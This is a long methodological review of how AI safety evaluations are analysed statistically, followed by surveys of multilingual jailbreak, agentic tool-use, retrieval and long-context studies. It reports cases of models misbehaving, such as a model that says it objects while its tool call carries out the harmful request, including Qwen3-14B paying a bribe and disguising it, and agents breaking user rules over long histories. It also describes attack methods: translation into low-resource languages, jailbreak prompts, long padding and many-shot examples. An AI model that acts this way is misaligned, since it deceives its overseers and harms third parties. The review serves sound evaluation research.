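The study's comparison with the previous generation of models has a simpler problem. The study reports that attack success fell from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 14.7% for GPT-5, but the first figure is for English only and the second averages both languages. In English alone, GPT-5's rate was 18.1%.

### Slopes for prompts and judges

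A random intercept moves a prompt's log-odds by the same amount in every condition. But translation may make one request much easier to get through and leave another unchanged. A random slope allows for this by replacing u_i with

u_i + s_i × Hindi,

where s_i is how far the effect of Hindi on prompt i differs from its average effect. Suppose the average effect is +1.0 and the slopes have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 50 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives the average effect a standard error of 1.5/√50, or 0.21, however many replies the testers collect. A regression without the slope leaves this out, so its interval for Hindi keeps shrinking as replies accumulate. The slopes also widen the spread among prompts in Hindi. If they are unrelated to the intercepts, the same coefficient of +1.0 corresponds to an average rate of 15.0% instead of 11.2%.

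Analysts often include random intercepts but leave out random slopes. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) sent the same prompts repeatedly, varying the modality and whether the model could search the web, and every regression in it has a random intercept for prompts but no random slopes. A practical reason to omit slopes is that, with one yes or no per prompt in each condition, the data contain almost no information about them, and the fitting software may fail to converge. To estimate slopes, testers need more than one reply per condition for at least some prompts. They can then include slopes only for the covariates on which the safety claim depends.

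Judge models can also have their own slopes, meaning that the measured difference between conditions can depend on the judge. In the pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), the judges differed mostly in their intercepts. Replacing one judge with another raised the overall unsafe compliance rate from 6.4% to 17.4%, while one of the main differences between conditions moved only from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. That is reassuring for comparing conditions but not for drawing an envelope, because at a tolerance of 10% the same replies would pass with one judge and fail with the other.

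More prompts cannot average out a judge's slope. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked this out for judges that score the quality of chatbots' answers, using 350,000 judgments by nine judge models. If σ²_s is the variance among the systems' true scores and σ²_sj is the variance from judges favoring particular systems, the reliability of a one-judge test can never exceed

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj),

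because the number of questions does not appear in it. On one benchmark, MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges, which included a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with the six current ones. Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of scoring each separately, raised it to 0.99. Unfortunately, a preference between two replies does not reveal how often either condition produces harm, so an envelope still needs separate labels and more than one judge.

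With two or three judges, the regression can hardly estimate how much judges vary in general, so it is better to give each judge a fixed effect and report the results for each. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) goes further and recommends a single Bayesian regression that estimates the models' performance and the judges' biases together, so that uncertainty about the judges carries over into the result.

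### Partial pooling

Suppose a tester has 100 prompts in each of ten languages. Estimating every language separately gives noisy rates, while a single rate for all ten hides the differences. Partial pooling is a compromise in which the languages' log-odds come from a common distribution, and the fit pulls each estimate toward the group mean. Approximately,

pooled estimate = w × (the language's own log-odds) + (1 − w) × (the group mean), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²),

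where τ is the standard deviation among languages and s is the standard error of the language's own estimate.

If Hindi has 8 failures in 100, the group mean corresponds to 2% and τ is 0.5, then w is about 0.65 and the pooled rate for Hindi is 5.0%. With 80 failures in 1,000, w is 0.95 and the pooled rate is 7.5%. Pooling usually reduces the overall error across the ten languages, because extreme results in small samples are partly luck. But it also makes a dangerous language look safer, and this effect is larger the less the testers sampled that language. The formula assumes that nobody had a reason to expect Hindi to differ from the other nine. If the other nine all have far more training text than Hindi, the group mean is the wrong value to pull Hindi's rate toward.

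*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents UK AISI's Bayesian framework for AI evaluation, which is built around partial pooling. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst first states a prior, a distribution of values considered plausible before the test, and then updates it with the data. UK AISI's software, also called *HiBayES*, applies the method to logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool.

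In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The average over all the answers is about 78%, close to the reasoning score because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, so the number of questions in each no longer determines its weight. Equal weighting is also a choice, however, and an operator whose users mostly write code should weight the domains by the operational profile.

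Luettgau and colleagues call the prior in this example mildly informative, but it makes a standard deviation among domains of more than about 0.2 log-odds unlikely, and the two domains turned out to be almost 1.8 apart. The thousands of answers in the example easily overrode the prior, but a small safety test might not have enough data to do so. If τ stayed at 0.1 in the Hindi example, 8 failures in 100 would become a pooled rate of 2.2%. The framework recommends prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior alone to see whether they look sensible. For a safety test, the simulations should include some languages that are far worse than the rest.

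Luettgau and colleagues say the framework gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The stability comes from the other evaluations and the prior. Twenty runs without a failure, taken alone, give a 95% upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, so any claimed bound of 2% depends almost entirely on those sources.

Their rule for equivalence is also too loose. They call two models equivalent if one model's interval lies inside the other's, but an interval from ten runs may be wide enough to contain almost any other. Fixing an equivalence margin in advance avoids this problem.

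On GAIA, a benchmark of agent tasks, a model usually passes all ten attempts at a task or fails all ten. A beta-binomial model fit these data better than an ordinary binomial one because it draws a separate probability for each task from a distribution that can concentrate near 0 and 1. Results on harmful prompts may look similar if a model always refuses most of them and always helps with a few. But the comparison does not rule out normal random effects, because the prior kept the spread among tasks small in both models. Testers should fit both kinds of model and compare the predicted share of prompts that always fail with the observed share.

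### Conditions without a single failure

A model that rarely fails will have no failures in some conditions. The best-fitting log-odds for such a condition is minus infinity, and ordinary regression software returns a huge negative coefficient with a meaningless standard error. Statisticians call this separation. One solution is to drop the cases that cause it, as *Lumen-bench* (2026) did with three models that had no harmful outcomes, but the results then describe only models that failed at least once.

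Separation also occurs when a model refuses every prompt in a group. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal of biology research prompts and found that Anthropic's models refused every prompt in the riskiest of three groups. The estimated odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for others, or 13 times as high without the riskiest group.

A prior keeps the estimate finite but also partly determines it. If 100 Hindi prompts produce no failures, and we treat the English baseline of −4 log-odds as known and ignore differences between prompts, the 95% upper bound on the Hindi failure rate is 3.0% without a prior. The bound falls to about 1.7% with Ford and colleagues' prior for each effect, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A standard deviation of 5 lowers it further, to 0.9%, although that prior seems more neutral.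 This happens because a wide prior on the log-odds scale puts a lot of weight on rates extremely close to zero.

At a tolerance of 2%, Hindi is outside the envelope based on the data alone but inside it with either prior. A tester who relies on a prior should report the bounds with and without it and say where the prior came from. Results for similar languages on the same model would be a reasonable source, unlike a default setting in the software.

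### Cluster-robust regression as an alternative

A cluster-robust regression fits an ordinary logistic equation without random effects, then calculates standard errors that allow outcomes within a cluster, such as all the replies to one prompt, to be correlated. Generalized estimating equations (GEE) are a related method that also estimates the correlation. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), the correlation was 0.45 for 23,874 replies to 199 harmful prompts. Those replies estimate an overall rate about as precisely as 440 independent replies would.

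A mixed model estimates the effect of Hindi on a particular prompt, while a cluster-robust regression estimates its effect on the average rate. In the example, Hindi multiplies the odds for any given prompt by 2.7, but it raises the average rate from 5.5% to 11.2%, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. Both figures are correct, but the regression leads directly to the average needed for an envelope and doesn't require prompt effects to follow a normal distribution. The mixed model provides partial pooling, an estimate of the spread among prompts, and predictions for the worst prompts.

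Choosing the wrong cluster can cause a larger error than choosing the wrong method. Weidener and colleagues analyzed 12,684 replies from 18 models, four of them Anthropic's, and estimated an odds ratio of 21. Its 95% interval was 14.6 to 30.3 when they clustered by prompt and 5.7 to 77.6 when they clustered by model. The wider interval is the right one because a comparison between developers depends on how many models each has, and sending more prompts to the same 18 models adds little information. Their mixed model also supports clustering by model, since it estimated a variance of 2.70 among models and 0.85 among prompts. Even the wider interval is approximate, because cluster-robust methods tend to produce intervals that are too narrow when there are only 18 clusters.

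Narrower intervals are not a reason to prefer a mixed model. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) fit a Bayesian mixed model and a cluster-robust regression to the same refusal data, and the mixed model gave narrower intervals. The paper attributes this partly to the mixed model's stronger assumptions and partly to an approximation that understates extreme values in small samples. A careful analyst would fit both models and check the mixed model's assumptions if the results differ greatly.

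Neither method corrects a regression that omits an important interaction. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* first fitted language effects pooled across all its models, but this averaged together effects that went in opposite directions in different models. It therefore reports language effects separately for each model.

### A fixed set of questions or a population

Keller and colleagues also argue for mixed models in NIST AI 800-3, their February 2026 report that distinguishes benchmark accuracy (on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (on all similar questions). They analyzed 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages).

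The point estimates for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are usually close, but their uncertainty differs. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, where only the randomness of the model's answers matters. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, because the choice of questions also adds uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but it required more assumptions.

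The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies. They were more consistent on each table question, but the table questions differed more from one another. In a safety test, a pattern like the one on the table task would mean that particular prompts reliably get through, which a developer can look for and fix. A pattern like the one on the fallacy task would mean that a user who is refused can often succeed by sending the same prompt again.

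NIST also uses the estimated difficulty of each question to look for faulty ones. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates bore little relation to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. In a safety test, a prompt labeled harmful that has an unusually high u_i is worth rereading, because it may be a mislabeled harmless request. Testers should remove it only under a rule written beforehand, or they will end up deleting the model's failures.

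NIST AI 800-3 measures correct answers rather than harmful compliance, but for either outcome, an estimate for a whole population assumes that the test prompts are a random sample from it. Safety prompts rarely are, since testers write them to be difficult and keep the ones they find interesting. Ford and colleagues' 363 scenarios came from 26 people, about 14 each, and scenarios by the same person are likely to resemble each other. Adding a random effect for the scenario's author would account for this resemblance and probably widen the intervals. The estimate would still cover only scenarios that similar testers might write, and applying it to real users' requests would require a separate argument that those requests resemble the scenarios.

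## How language changes safety behavior

Two papers from October 2023 showed how much the language of a request can affect a model's safety behavior. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and labeled the replies by hand. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The study's headline figure of 79% is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages, so it applies to someone who tries all four. The equivalent figure for four high-resource languages was 11%.

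Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the English prompts, 10.2% on average in the other languages, and 28.3% in Bengali. For GPT-4 the figures were 1.0%, 6.0% and 12.7%. On average, the unsafe rate was higher in languages with less text on the web, but the amount of text did not reliably predict the rate for an individual language. ChatGPT's rate was 7.9% in both Vietnamese, classed as high-resource, and Swahili, classed as low-resource.

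Deng and colleagues repeated the test with a jailbreak prompt, a text written to get around refusals, before each request. ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to 72% in English and averaged 81% in the other languages. Translation added about 2.9 to the log-odds of an unsafe response without the jailbreak prompt, but only 0.5 with it. A regression that left out this negative interaction would predict an unsafe rate of about 98% for translated requests with the jailbreak prompt.

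### Translation alone in 2026

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) repeated the translation test on seven later models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They translated Deng and colleagues' English prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, and kept the 47 prompts with the best translations. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to 17.4% of the prompts in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every other harmful-answer rate was below 10%, and every model did best in English.

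Marx and Dunaiski contrast these results with a 2023 rate of 83.49% for Swahili, but that rate comes from the runs with the jailbreak prompt. The rate for translation alone was 7.9%, so the newer results show no clear improvement in Swahili. The evidence of progress is stronger in Zulu, where GPT-4 had complied with 53% of requests, although the two studies used different requests.

The test was also small. With 47 prompts, the 95% interval around 17.4% runs from roughly 9% to 31%, and even a model with no failures would have an upper bound of about 6%. The test therefore could not have shown that any of the seven models belonged inside an envelope with a 2% tolerance in any of these languages.

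The same study included longer conversations, in which the rates of harmful responses were much higher in every language. When native speakers replaced the translation software, the average rate in isiZulu rose from 49% to 62%, which Marx and Dunaiski attribute to better translation. But the rate also rose in English, which needed no translation, from 73% to 88%, so at least part of the increase probably came from people adapting their questions during the conversation.

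Newer results for single prompts are mixed. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of ten African languages, and higher rates for the same prompts in English. Measured refusal rates in the African languages rose when the researchers switched to their own evaluator, perhaps because it could read long inputs without cutting them off. But the gap between languages is not always wide. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful prompts in all nine arrangements of languages.

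Over-refusal can vary with language too. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 ordinary medical questions to four models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, compared with 0.4% overall. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, or about 2 of 3,600 questions.

### Thirty models and five languages

*Lumen-bench*, from October 2026, tests what models do when they have tools, whereas the previous studies of harmful requests judged what models wrote. Its developers wrote 108 scenarios in Portuguese, each a short workplace request to do something clearly wrong, such as exclude single mothers from a hiring process. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi.

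Each scenario had six pressure conditions. One was the plain request, and the other five each added a sentence that invoked a superior, a deadline, the habits of colleagues, a claimed approval or earlier cooperation. Each scenario also ran with two system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The neutral prompt described the model's role and tools, and the ethical one added instructions to consider each request carefully, refuse harmful ones and explain why. With five languages, this makes 6,480 runs per model and 194,400 for all 30 models.

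The models had 21 ordinary tools, for example to filter job applicants or delete files. Because a careful model might use a tool to report a request, the developers counted tool calls at four levels, each stricter than the last:

| Level | What counts | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Any tool call | 17,791 |
| L1 | Any call except a read-only database query | 16,878 |
| L2 | A call from L1 with at least one meaningful argument | 16,822 |
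| L3 | A call from L2 that, according to a judge model, carries out the harmful request | 15,940 |

The last step removes few runs overall, but it matters for some models. Qwen3.5-35B made meaningful calls in 5.05% of its runs and harmful ones in 0.88%. When told to delete the evidence of a data breach, MiniMax-M2.7 instead reported the request to the compliance department. That report would count as a violation at the first three levels.

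To test the effect of language, the researchers subtracted each model's harmful-action rate in English from its rate in another language on the same scenarios. They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 30 differences by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. Each model counts once, so one very bad model cannot produce a significant result alone. The p-values below are adjusted for the four comparisons under each system prompt.

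| Compared with English | Ethical prompt: models higher / lower / tied | p | Neutral prompt: models higher / lower / tied | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14 / 4 / 12 | 0.006 | 18 / 8 / 4 | 0.035 |
| Portuguese | 14 / 5 / 11 | 0.007 | 13 / 11 / 6 | 0.18 |
| Spanish | 10 / 8 / 12 | 0.37 | 22 / 4 / 4 | 0.003 |
| Mandarin | 7 / 9 / 14 | 0.46 | 19 / 7 / 4 | 0.16 |

Most of the differences are small. Among the 28 models with complete data, Hindi raised the harmful-action rate by an average of 2.0 percentage points under the ethical prompt and 4.0 under the neutral one. Portuguese raised it by 0.4 and 2.0 points. These averages exclude two models, including Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate under the ethical prompt was 1.23% in English and 40.22% in Hindi. It refused a request in English to show only male applicants, but called the filter when asked in Hindi.

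Averaging Hindi's effect across models would therefore mislead buyers of Llama-3.1-8B and of almost any other model. Ford and colleagues had the same problem with English and Spanish, where the direction of the effect depended on the model.

Nobody who knew both languages systematically reviewed the translations, so part of the Hindi effect may come from the translation. The Portuguese scenarios are the originals, so translation into Portuguese cannot explain their higher rates, but the English versions they are compared with are translations. The Hindi result under the neutral prompt is also fragile, since its p-value rises to 0.08 when the analysis includes only the 102 scenarios with complete coverage. One of the developers checked 83 of the judge's labels, all in Portuguese, so the judge's accuracy in Hindi is unknown. But counting calls at L1, which needs no judge, supports the same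 four language differences.

### The system prompt

Replacing the ethical system prompt with the neutral one raised the pooled harmful-action rate from 2.76% to 13.64%. Those rates give an odds ratio of 5.6, while the researchers' regression gives 11.5 (95% interval 6.5 to 20.1). Much of the gap arises because the regression compares each model with itself, while the pooled rates average over very different models. Averaging over prompts shrank the effect of Hindi in the earlier example in the same way.

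For most of these models, a few lines of instructions affected safety behavior more than the choice among five languages did. A refusal rate measured with such instructions is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave if a customer deletes them. Even with the instructions, Llama-3.1-8B took the harmful action 40% of the time in Hindi.

The pressure sentences had smaller effects. Under the neutral prompt, the rate was 12.3% without pressure, 15.1% when the user claimed that somebody had already approved the request, and 10.7% when the user said that all their colleagues did it. None of the 40 comparisons showed a significant interaction between language and pressure after correction for multiple tests.

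### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In 8.57% of the runs with a meaningful call (1,441 of 16,822), the judge found that the model had refused or objected in its text while its tool call carried out the harmful request. The developers call this the say-do gap. In one Portuguese run, a user asked Qwen3-14B to bribe an environmental inspector and record the payment as consulting. The model made the payment, changed the description, and then warned that bribery is prohibited.

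To see whether such calls would have had any effect, the researchers replayed them on a simulated company with invented employees, files and records. At least one thing changed in 69% of the runs where the model had objected, compared with 74% of those where its text went along with the request. (A change is not always harmful, and some of the simulated tools log an attempt without checking that its target exists.)

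A judge that read only the text could count all 1,441 runs as safe. It would then miss 9% of the harmful actions overall, but 59% (137 of 231) for Llama-4-Scout.

The gap looks much larger in some languages than in others. Under the ethical prompt, it made up 40% of the meaningful calls in Mandarin and 3% in Spanish. But Llama-3.1-8B alone produced 218 of the 268 Mandarin cases, so the Mandarin figure mostly reflects that model's behavior.

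We are uncertain how common the say-do gap is, partly because objections can be hard to distinguish from disclaimers. The developer who checked the labels agreed with 14 of the judge's 21 say-do labels. Adjusting for the errors in that small sample raises the estimated share from 8.57% to 12.9%, with an interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. On a shared set of 607 responses, labels from three judge models from different companies gave shares between 6.9% and 8.7%.

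### Fetching a page and writing the answer

When a model with a search tool gets a harmful request, it can decline to look for material or decline to use what it finds. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* measures these two decisions separately. The researchers gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that directly helped with the request. The model first decided whether to fetch the page. If it chose to, it read a stored copy and wrote an answer. The researchers varied the language of the request, the page and the required answer one at a time.

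Translating the request had the clearest effect. The models fetched the page for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and for an average of 67.4% in six other languages. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 21.3% in English to 77.4% in Igbo.

To check whether the models just used tools more freely in other languages, the researchers also sent harmless requests to summarize a page. Four commercial models fetched the page for about 95% of these in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so they had become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. The effect persisted when the user gave no address and the model had to decide whether to go online. When the researchers also translated the system prompt and tool descriptions, as a company launching a local version might, the same four models' fetch rate for harmful requests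 rose by another 6 to 12 percentage points.

For the four commercial models, 17.7% of harmful requests in English led to both a fetched page and a harmful answer, compared with 28.2% to 55.3% in the other languages. This share is a closer measure of harmful compliance than page fetching alone, since a model can fetch a page and still not give a harmful answer.

Translating only the page made no consistent difference, perhaps because the models still answered mostly in English. The researchers therefore kept the request in English and the page in translation, and changed only the language the model had to answer in. On requests where the commercial models fetched the page under both instructions, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% when they had to answer in English to 57.4% when they had to answer in the page's language. The increase was 12.3 points for Chinese and Hindi, but only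 1.4 points for Igbo and Swahili, which could be chance. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English.

Once a model has tools, "Hindi" is too coarse a covariate for a regression, because a Hindi speaker asking about an English page and an English speaker asking for a Hindi answer are different conditions.

### When low ability looks like safety

Once they had fetched the page, four small open models in the same study, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% of the time in four low-resource languages. The lower rate is weak evidence of safer behavior, because the models often hadn't understood the question in those languages. When the researchers asked them to summarize the aim of each request without any tools, they succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests and for between 10.0% and 48.4% of those in the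 low-resource languages.

The researchers then had a model sort some of the non-harmful answers by type. Of 200 answers that the small models had to write in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% were either language deflections, in which a small model declined because it had difficulty with the language, or unusable answers. The remaining 8.5% were judged at least partly harmful. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were genuine refusals and 79.2% were deflections or unusable answers.

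Some vague answers may be a deliberate way of withholding help. If these don't count as failures, the 51.5% falls to 34.5%. No human checked the categories. The pattern also doesn't hold for the larger models, whose non-harmful answers in this test were mostly real refusals in every language.

In Deng and colleagues' 2023 data, Vicuna, an open model without safety training, gave unsafe answers to 57% of prompts in English and 23% in Bengali. But 75% of its Bengali replies were incoherent or irrelevant, and only 2% were safe. Of the coherent, relevant replies, 93% were unsafe in Bengali and 60% in English.

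A rough model shows what can happen when ability improves. Let u be the share of harmful requests that a model understands well enough to act on, and c the share of those with which it complies. If we ignore harm produced by accident,

harmful compliance rate = u × c.

If a model understands 30% of harmful requests in some language and complies with 40% of those, it complies with 12% of harmful requests overall. If its successor understands 90% and still complies with 40% of those, the overall rate triples to 36%, although nobody has weakened its safety training. To keep the overall rate at 12%, the successor would have to comply with only about 13% of the requests it understands. Better comprehension might reduce compliance with understood requests, since a model that understands a request may also recognize that it is harmful, but testers have to check this.

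Some evidence suggests that a model can be more harmful in languages it handles better. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta et al., 2026) tested persuasive harmful prompts in Indian languages and found that a model trained mainly on Hindi and English complied with 68.3% of the prompts in Hindi but 26.2% in Bengali.

A low harmful compliance rate in a language should therefore come with evidence that the model can do legitimate work in that language. *Lumen-bench* checks this for 11 of its scenarios by pairing each with a harmless task that uses the same kind of tool. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Claude Haiku 4.5 took a harmful action, but Gemini completed all 110 harmless tasks and Claude completed only 61. Llama-3.1-8B completed 22.

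### Why refusals weaken

One common explanation for weaker safety behavior outside English is that developers do most of their safety training in English, while the web text used in pretraining gives a model some ability in many other languages. Deng and colleagues tested whether safety training in more languages would help. They had ChatGPT generate safety examples and ordinary ones and translate them into nine languages, then trained it on the resulting 500 pairs. Its average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%, but its accuracy on two general tests also fell as the share of safety examples grew.

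SeaLLM-v2, a model tuned for Southeast Asian languages, fits the same explanation. Its unsafe rate was between 3% and 6% in Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese, but 26% in Bengali and 30% in Swahili. But its developers also gave it more pretraining text in the Southeast Asian languages, so it probably understood them better too. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* points out that separating the two causes would require details of the training data for each language and controlled comparisons that vary pretraining and safety training independently.

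Another explanation is that models fail to recognize harmful requests in languages they know poorly. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones.

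As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Aziz and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful prompts, subtracted the average for harmless prompts, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction v. For a new prompt x with activations h(x), the harmfulness score is

s(x) = h(x) · v,

which measures how far the activations point in the harmful direction. The researchers took v from ten high-resource languages. When they removed this direction from the activations, one model stopped refusing almost entirely and the other two refused less than 15% of harmful requests, so the direction plays a part in refusal and doesn't just accompany it.

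The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time. But the scores of harmful prompts were lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse. Adding the direction back restored many refusals. The researchers used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language to set a threshold for when to add it. This selective approach widened the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts from about 34 points to 54.5.

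So these models often have usable information about harm that doesn't lead to a refusal. This is compatible with the small models' failed summaries in the retrieval study, because detecting that a prompt's topic is dangerous takes less understanding than stating what the user wants. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the score may partly reflect differences in topic or style.

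The signal is less dependable in some other languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, measured how often Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse harmful requests, and then added the English refusal direction to its activations:

| Language | Not refused | Not refused after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% |
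| Yoruba | 61.5% | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% |

The English direction almost restored refusal in Belarusian, but in Bashkir and Tajik the model still failed to refuse more than 40% of requests. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts helped little even in those languages. Ivanova also found that harmful and harmless prompts formed much less distinct clusters in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba than in English. This doesn't contradict Aziz and colleagues, because two groups can overlap as clusters and still differ along one direction. But it suggests that recalibrating an English signal will work better in some languages than in others.

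Ivanova tested only one model and counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance. If Qwen misunderstood many of the Tajik requests, its harmful compliance rate is lower than 92%, and its poor understanding of Tajik explains some of what looks like missing safety training.

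## How context and conversation length change safety behavior

Testers use "length" to mean four different things: the number of tokens the model receives, the position of the harmful request among them, the number of turns in the conversation, and the amount of related or harmful material in the earlier text. A harmful request after a 50,000-token contract and the same request after 100 short messages are both "long context" tests, but the contract takes one turn and the messages may contain only 5,000 tokens.

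Input length, the position of the request, the number of turns and the content of earlier text could each affect refusal. If developers train a model mostly on short sequences, a very long input is unfamiliar to it, whatever the input contains. A request far from the end of the input has to influence the reply across a long stretch of text. Each extra turn is another chance for the model to fail, and it gives a persistent user another reply to work from. Earlier text can also contain a pattern for the model to continue, such as a series of harmful answers.

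### Padding up to 200,000 tokens

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) varied the amount, position and type of text around a fixed task. The study used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents carry out harmful or benign tasks with simulated tools. It used the easiest version, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call, so that the agents' ability would not limit the results at the start. It then added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them.

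The table gives the results for random padding after the task.

| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | Refusal of harmful tasks | Task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | About 5% without padding, nearly 40% at 200,000 | Benign fell from 80% to 40%, harmful to a third of its starting value |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | About 80% without padding, 40% or 10% at 200,000 | Benign fell to zero at 200,000 |
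| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | 10–20% in most categories, with a jump near the window's limit | Benign fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high at every length tested | Harmful, already low, fell slightly |

Grok has two figures because the paper's abstract gives its final refusal rate as about 10%, while the results section gives it as half the original 80%, or 40%. The paper also reports the DeepSeek result at 200,000 tokens, which exceeds the model's 128,000-token window.

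According to the abstract, the two models with the largest context windows had lost more than half their performance at 100,000 tokens, on both benign and harmful tasks. This description fits Grok better than GPT-4.1-nano. Grok's scores collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1-nano declined gradually and had lost half its benign score at 200,000.

The type of padding mattered too. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related text, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Grok showed no such order. Both models kept their scores longer when the padding came before the task, which put the instructions close to where the model began to act. These comparisons concern scores on harmful tasks, not refusal rates. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), a separate study, found that the position of a harmful request within long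 harmless text also changed how often models complied.

### Telling lost ability from changed refusal

An agent that fails a harmful task at 200,000 tokens may have refused it or may have lost track of the instructions. Benign tasks of the same kind help separate the two, because a loss of ability should lower both scores. For GPT-4.1-nano, the benign score halved, and the share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. If the two changes acted independently, the harmful score should have fallen to

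(40 / 80) × (60 / 95) = 0.32

of its starting value, which is close to the measured third. Both changes therefore seem to have contributed. (The sum is rough. It ignores the partial credit AgentHarm gives for steps completed before a refusal, and any refusals of benign tasks.)

Grok refused fewer harmful tasks at 200,000 tokens, but it could no longer complete benign ones either, so the drop in refusals did not lead to more harmful compliance. Its inability to complete tasks made it look safer than it was, and the same happened with small models in low-resource languages.

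A rising refusal rate is not necessarily a good sign either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the new refusals. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its ability kept falling. Testers should therefore also report refusals of benign tasks at every length. A small share of refusals came only after the agent had made at least one tool call, and that share grew with length, especially for Grok.

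### What the earlier text contains

In 2024, Anil and colleagues filled long contexts with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, and found that models from several developers became more likely to answer a new one. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated their main quantitative result on Llama 3.1 8B. If p(n) is the probability the model gives to a harmful reply after n examples, the relationship is a power law, in its simplest form

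−log p(n) = C × n^(−a).

With invented values of C = 8 and a = 0.5, p is 0.03% after one example, 1.8% after 4, 14% after 16 and 37% after 64. Testers who stopped at four examples would find the model just within a 2% tolerance.

Harmless text can also change safety behavior by separating a rule from the moment when it applies. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task with a safety rule, such as asking before deleting any email, and had the user resume the task later. They tested short and long histories, each with and without a reminder of the rule, and ran 103 scenarios five times in each condition. The table shows how often four of their seven models completed the task but broke the rule.

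| Model | Short, reminder | Short, no reminder | Long, reminder | Long, no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

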